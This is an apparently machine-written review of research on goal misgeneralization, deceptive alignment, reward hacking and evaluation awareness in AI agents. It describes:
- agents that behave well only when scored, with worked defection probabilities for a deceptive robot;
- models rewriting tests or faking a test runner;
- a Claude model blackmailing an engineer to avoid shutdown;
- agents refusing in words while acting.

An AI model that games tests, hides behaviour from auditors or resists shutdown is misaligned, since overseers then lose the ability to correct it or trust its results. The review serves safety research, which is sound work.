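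A training objective can depend only on what the agent does in scored episodes. If two agents behave identically in all of them, the objective gives both the same value, and every update computed from those episodes is the same for both. Baum and colleagues add that hidden tests have the same problem because they are also scored episodes. They contrast this with ordinary goal misgeneralization, where more varied data can resolve the ambiguity. Here, they write, the data that would resolve it are "not sparse but unobtainable".

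Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where α, the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, is close to 0. Here α is exactly 0, and running more episodes cannot raise it.

Baum and colleagues state two further assumptions that the argument needs. Deployment must include episodes that nobody scores, and the agent must be able to predict better than chance which episodes those are. The second is needed because the agent cannot directly observe whether an episode is scored, so it acts on its estimate. For example, an email agent that cannot tell whether anyone is reviewing its traffic has no cue for switching its behavior.

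There is some evidence for this ability in language models. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 (2023) whether news articles could have been part of its pre-training data, and it classified all of them correctly. This task tested only whether a text was newer than the model's data, which is easier than recognising a test. Baum and colleagues cite later work in which the best model scored 0.83 at telling evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline scored 0.92.

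Random audits could remove the cue that distinguishes scored episodes from unscored ones. Suppose developers record every deployed episode in the same way, then randomly choose 1% to score. The agent can't tell while acting which episodes will count. Baum and colleagues object that whatever marks an interaction as logged becomes a cue, but choosing episodes after they end leaves no such mark.

The penalty would have to be large enough to make up for the low chance of an audit. If breaking the rule gains the agent 0.05 and the audit rate is 1%, a penalty of 1 reduces its expected reward by only 0.01, so the agent still gains by breaking the rule. The penalty would have to exceed 5 to outweigh the gain. Audits also come too late if a single violation does irreversible harm, and they miss whatever the agent does through channels that developers don't record. Baum and colleagues consider such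 channels a particular danger with agents that choose their own tools.

### Agents that behave well to avoid correction

An agent might also behave well in training because it wants to keep its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this deceptive alignment. In the paper's example, designers want a robot on a 3-by-3 grid to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The robot will run five episodes, and the designers will correct it only after the first two.

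If a robot whose goal is to reach B goes there in the first episode, the designers change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, nobody changes its goal, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understood this would behave perfectly throughout training so that it could keep its goal of reaching B.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode and across changes to its parameters. It must understand, at least to some degree, that training is selecting it for a particular objective and what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of correction to end at some point. The CoinRun and maze agents almost certainly met none of these conditions, so the experiments with them are not evidence for or against deceptive alignment.

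Varied training does not clearly settle which goal an agent pursues, because the agent can learn the designers' goal in two ways. Training can make that goal the agent's own, which Hubinger and colleagues call internalization. Or the agent can learn what the designers want as a fact about the world, and act on it for its own reasons. More varied tasks teach this fact more thoroughly. Once the agent always acts as the designers wish, its own goal no longer affects its reward, so training does little to change that goal. Which outcome occurs may depend on whether the agent works out the designers' objective before training has corrected its own.

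Making training and deployment look alike would weaken a deceptive agent but might not stop it. Suppose the robot cannot tell which of the five episodes it is in and goes to B with probability *p* each time. The expected number of visits to B is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* + (1 − *p*)² · 3*p*

The first two terms are the probabilities that the robot goes to B and gets corrected in the first episode and in the second. The sum is largest at *p* = 5/9, about 0.56 (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61). At that value the robot averages 1.13 visits to B, barely more than the one it gets by going straight there, and the designers catch it 80% of the time.

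The robot's odds improve when deployment is much longer than training. With N training episodes and a very long deployment, its best choice is to go to B with probability about 1/(N + 1) in each episode. For large N, it then gets through training uncorrected about 37% of the time, so a thousand flawless episodes would not rule out such an agent.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that designers could hide every difference between training and deployment. Developers usually want a system to solve problems that training did not contain, and those problems are a sign of deployment. For example, nobody could put the factors of a very large number in a training level before someone had computed them, so an agent that saw the factors could infer that training was probably over.

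### When a rival goal is harmless

A rival goal does no harm if situations in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, because the agent then does as well in deployment as in training. A robot that works in one warehouse, with a scoring program that reads its true position, may come close to meeting this condition. Its designers can ignore goals that would make it fail only in an office building.

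Broader training may still leave a goal undecided when deployment necessarily includes something that training cannot. A code checker is useful mainly for code that people find hard to check, so designers cannot reliably label the cases that matter most. Similarly, an autonomous agent saves work only if people don't have to review everything it does.

Hubinger and colleagues agree that a small shift between training and deployment need not be a problem for current systems, if it is small in the respects that matter for the task. But with a deceptive agent, any difference that reveals the end of training, even one irrelevant to the task such as a change in date format, would be enough to cause a problem.

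### Whether training would favour such goals

Even if training cannot rule out a goal, an agent may be unlikely to learn it. The agents in earlier experiments learned some of the goals that fit their training levels far more often than others.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training most easily finds the goals with the shortest descriptions, the number of easier rivals grows exponentially with the length of the intended goal's description. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter rivals. But one level can penalise many rivals at once. If each new level penalised half of those remaining, 20 levels would penalise them all. Their number is a serious problem only for groups of rivals that agree on every available level, such as the goals of different deceptive agents.

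The direction of the bias is uncertain for these goals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive agent has to use computation to look for chances to defect, so a penalty on computing time should favour an agent that shares its designers' goal. But a deceptive agent can work out parts of that goal from its surroundings instead of storing all of it, so a preference for short descriptions might favour deception. They call their analysis speculative.

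Baum and colleagues see a similar balance. An agent that always follows a rule is simpler, since it never has to check whether anyone is scoring. But a pre-trained model already adapts to context, so it may need little extra learning to follow the rule only when it is being scored. They take no side, because they claim only that behaviour in scored episodes cannot prove which kind of agent training has produced. This could be true even if training usually produces the right kind.

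They go further and argue that repeated rounds of testing and retraining select for agents that pass tests. Suppose that of 100 candidate agents, 60 always follow a rule, 30 break it openly and 10 break it only when nobody is scoring. Discarding the 30 open offenders raises the share of hidden offenders from 10% to 14%, but testing alone does not favour them over the compliant agents, which still outnumber them six to one. Retraining the 30 is more dangerous. If most of them learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up, hidden offenders could become a large minority. How many would do so is an empirical question that the argument does not settle.

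### Evidence other than behaviour

Baum and colleagues' result covers training objectives that depend only on behaviour in scored episodes. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. Neither result covers a method that also uses information from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes, to provide feedback during training.

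Such methods would have something to look for even while the agent behaves perfectly, because an agent that follows a rule only when someone is scoring it has to estimate whether someone is, including during training. Finding that estimate would not by itself show that the agent's behaviour depends on it. An agent may represent a fact without acting on it, as the maze agent did with the cheese, and a harmless agent may also represent whether it is in a test. A researcher could check by altering the estimate and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changed.

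Baum and colleagues object that an experiment that suppresses the estimate is still a scored episode, and that an agent trained on such experiments could come to rely on other cues. The objection is strongest if developers train on the results. If they use the experiment only as a test, the agent gets no feedback to learn new cues from, though discarding every agent that fails still selects for those that pass.

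Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about choosing agents by their internal workings. The selection process may have to be better at finding problems than the agent is at hiding them. At the time, they considered such methods out of reach because researchers understood networks too poorly. Mini and colleagues later worked out only part of how even the small maze agent finds cheese.

Some departures from indifference don't help. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a procedure that keeps training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. It rejects incompetent agents, but a competent evaluation simulator would pass.

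Baum and colleagues prefer to design the system around the agent so that violations are impossible. An email agent that cannot send private messages to outsiders will not disclose them, whatever goal it has learned. But this only works for harms that designers can block without also preventing the agent from doing its job. An agent that negotiates by email has to send some information to outsiders, and a filter that decides which messages are private may need the same kind of judgement that the designers could not be sure the agent had learned.

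## Language-model agents trained on many kinds of task

The maze and CoinRun agents each started as an untrained network and learned one game, scored by a program that correctly located the cheese or coin. Developers of language-model agents first train a network to predict text, then train it to answer requests in chat, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to complete tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

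That last stage can be very broad. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on code debugging, terminal operations, web development and general tool use. The coding tasks came from real problem reports on GitHub, and the agent earned its reward when its code passed unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Large-scale training on these coding tasks made the model better at other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) links success in unfamiliar domains to how much information the agent has to process in its training environments and how much planning the training tasks require.

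These results are about skill. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), which trains models in settings such as a shopping website and a simulated household, also measures success at tasks. Like Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun scores, these measurements can't show which goal an agent would pursue where getting a high score differs from doing what the designers intended.

### Telling a wrong reward from a wrong goal

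Goal misgeneralization requires a correct training reward, and language-model agents often don't have one. A coding agent can earn full reward for code that doesn't work by rewriting the unit tests or making the program exit before they run. This is called reward hacking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines the two failures separately, but warns that training on feedback can reward the appearance of correctness, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice.

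As in CoinRun, a tester can look for the difference between goal misgeneralization and a faulty reward by checking whether the bad behaviour earned reward in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained with a grader that did not detect changes to the unit tests. By the end of training, the model hacked around 80% of the time, while a baseline model almost never did. The reward was at fault there, and training on more kinds of coding task with the same grader would only have given the model more practice at hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four quite different environments, including one where the model could tamper with its own reward and one where it graded itself.

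The fault is harder to see when developers learn the reward from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. They prove that if people judge each step partly by the future reward they expect, a standard method of learning from comparisons between single steps counts that expectation as reward.

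Their example is an agent that cycles through three states. It waits in the first, loses 1 passing through the second, and earns a large reward in the third. Suppose the large reward is 20 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the first state. A full loop then earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the second state +1 instead of −1, the loop appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the second state appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and actually loses 1 at every step.

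This agent behaves like the one that hoarded keys in the keys-and-chests game, because both treat a means as an end. But the reward in that game was correct, so adding levels with spare keys would penalise hoarding. Scoring the same levels with the learned reward would encourage hoarding instead. A tester who sees only the behaviour can't tell which remedy applies.

### What reward hacking leads to outside training

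A flawed grader explains why a model hacks, but not why it would misbehave in situations unrelated to the grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this wider misbehavior in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about reward hacks, either in its prompt or through documents written to resemble ordinary training text, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also misbehaved on unrelated tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

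This is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training reward was wrong. But none of those environments rewarded sabotage, so the sabotage came partly from how the model generalized.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with public models and environments. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems that three known hacks could beat, and compared them with models trained the same way with the hacks disabled. The models learned to hack fairly reliably when the prompt described the hacks. When they knew about the hacks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

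Misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six tests. The smaller Olmo model trained on documents averaged 12.8% with one random seed and 10.0% with another. Most of the first figure came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time; it averaged 2.4% on the other five. With the second seed, the framing rate was 39%. The documents also raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their experiments. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from training on documents about hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

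In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and used a wider range of hackable coding environments. They designed many of the tasks so that no single memorised trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS 120b, one of their two models, still found a nearly universal trick. It replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

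| Study | Hackable training | Model told about hacks? | Misbehaviour on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's production coding environments | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Contest problems with three hacks | Yes | Present in some models and tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Many coding environments with varied hacks | No | Almost none |

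Yudelson and Ivanov's models carried their hacking over to new tasks, including a chess environment and one where they could take more processors than they should have. But they often tried one exploit and gave up. In a maze environment, the model rarely looked for the file that held the reward function, though it exploited the function when it did. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general goal of getting reward.

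The researchers considered whether the variety itself explains this, since a model that learns only a few hacks might start to act as "a hacker" in general, while one that learns dozens might just pick up dozens of separate habits. They doubt it, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as theirs and produced the strongest misalignment. The missing documents are a plausible alternative explanation. Both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour, so the models were capable of it. The three studies differ in model, documents and environments, so the table does not isolate the effect of breadth.

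### Safety training that covers only chat

Besides using task rewards, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to behave well, and for a long time they did this almost entirely in chat. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "Training-Scaffold-generalization" for the assumption behind this practice, that a model trained to behave well will still do so after someone connects it to tools and gives it a task.

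MacDiarmid and colleagues' misaligned model is a counterexample. After standard chat-based safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Such training does not correct a policy that behaves well in conversation and badly with tools, because that policy earns full reward on every conversation.

Refusals show the same gap in a simpler form. In a chat without tools, a model that writes a refusal also withholds help, much as an agent that reached the coin in CoinRun also reached the right-hand end. A model with tools can refuse in writing and still attempt the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted how often models did both. When the prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted the forbidden action in 211 of those cases (79.3%). With explicit safety instructions in the prompt, the rate ranged from 1.0% for a Claude model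 to 31.3% for a DeepSeek model. Some of the tool calls may have been exploratory steps that came before the refusal.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found, over 2,304 prompts, that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted what it did with tools. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a chat refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models, so a suppressed refusal can't fully explain those calls.

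Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on how developers scored refusals, which they mostly don't publish. The models are competent enough to use the tools, and they may have learned "write a refusal" as a proxy for "don't help". But if the grader read only the text, it rewarded the proxy directly, and the failure would be better described as a misspecified reward.

Training on text sometimes changes tool calls, although the proxy reading also predicts that it should not. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with helpful answers, none of which involved a tool. On new harmful requests, the share of tool calls that went ahead fell by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in a second and 61.5 in a third. A fourth model also became safer but stopped making some of the harmless calls. The experiment used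 one random seed, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. At least some networks link refusing in text to not acting, even without training data that connect the two.

### What wider safety training changes

The closest parallel to Langosco and colleagues' experiment with moved coins comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether a faulty reward had encouraged the blackmail, whether it had spread from other parts of training, or whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat without tools. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning improved the behaviour, which counts against the other two explanations.

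To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained copies of one model on different mixtures of safety environments. The original environments covered many topics, but each was a chat with a harmful request and little else. The altered versions kept the same requests but added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request, along with longer, more varied instructions. Models trained with some of the altered environments improved faster on tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

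Adding unused tools is a small change, but it varies something the chat environments held fixed. A model that was harmless only when it saw no tools would lose reward in the altered environments, so those environments work as distinguishing levels for that proxy. The benefit was modest. The paper's introduction says misalignment fell "substantially", while its results section calls the improvement small but significant.

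MacDiarmid and colleagues also report that more varied safety training reduced their model's misalignment, as did preventing the hacking and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

Kutasov and colleagues got larger effects by changing what the training examples contained. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples instead of learning from reward, but the researchers report similar effects with reinforcement learning. Amounts of text are in tokens (words or parts of words).

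| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model declining to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

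What the examples taught mattered more than how closely they resembled the tests. The second row is surprising under the coverage account, because its examples matched the tests as closely as possible and all showed the right action, yet they barely helped. The examples in the last row were the least like the tests, since the user rather than the model faces the dilemma and no tools are involved, but they worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

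OpenAI researchers found something similar using reinforcement learning itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution, across twelve domains. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

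They then rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, most of them far from medicine. On a set of impossible coding problems, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1, a large gain that still left the score poor.

A maze agent trained with the cheese in one region generally did not learn to seek it everywhere. Language models may differ because they have already learned from predicting text that honesty in one setting tends to go with honesty in others, so rewarding it in one setting also increases it elsewhere. The link seems weak, though, since scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11 across OpenAI's models.

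In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of good behaviour. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good behaviour improved significantly on seven. Varied situations were not enough by themselves. The reward also had to favour the intended behaviour in those situations, as it does in a level where the coin has been moved.

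Such training works less well when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took models already trained to have a particular character and trained them further with reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. In a model without the character training, hacking on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack in coding, though on text-only tasks they hacked about half as often. Mixing questions about the model's principles into about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the coding hacks.

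The conditional policy explains this too. A model that answers the questions well and cheats on the code earns full reward on both, so raising the share of questions from a quarter to a half would not penalise cheating. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness, but they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

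Good behaviour can persist through some bad training, as early goals did in Brown and Young's maze agents. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not had any reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model also lacked ordinary reinforcement learning, that might have given the same protection.

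### Whether models behave well only because they recognise the test

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can raise its score without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, but in situations far from them it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider the approach risky because it makes the test less useful for finding problems. A commenter on the forum post *broadening the training set for alignment* claimed that the same training had made Sonnet 4.5 better at noticing evaluations. This is not a measured result, but the hazard is real, because training on test scenarios teaches a model what tests look like.

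Even after models had improved on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic researchers found concerning behaviour when they wrote new simulated deployments and tested models in them. The models may have learned good behaviour only for certain kinds of situation, or they may recognise familiar tests and behave differently in unfamiliar ones. A tester could distinguish these explanations by keeping the situation the same and changing only how realistic it looks.

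Jagadeesh and colleagues provide a partial check of this kind. Sixteen of their 53 tests used data from real users, which should look less like a test to the model. Their model beat the baseline on 14 of the 16, so recognising artificial prompts can't account for all of the improvement. The average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Recognition might account for some of that difference, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

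Their model also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chat. On prompts that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusing more does not explain the gains.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that training models against covert actions reduced but did not eliminate them. In a separate run that aimed only at capabilities, a model also became more aware of being evaluated. Developers therefore can't prevent this awareness just by keeping test-like scenarios out of safety training. A model that acted on this awareness would have the kind of goal that Baum and colleagues describe, which depends on whether anyone is scoring.
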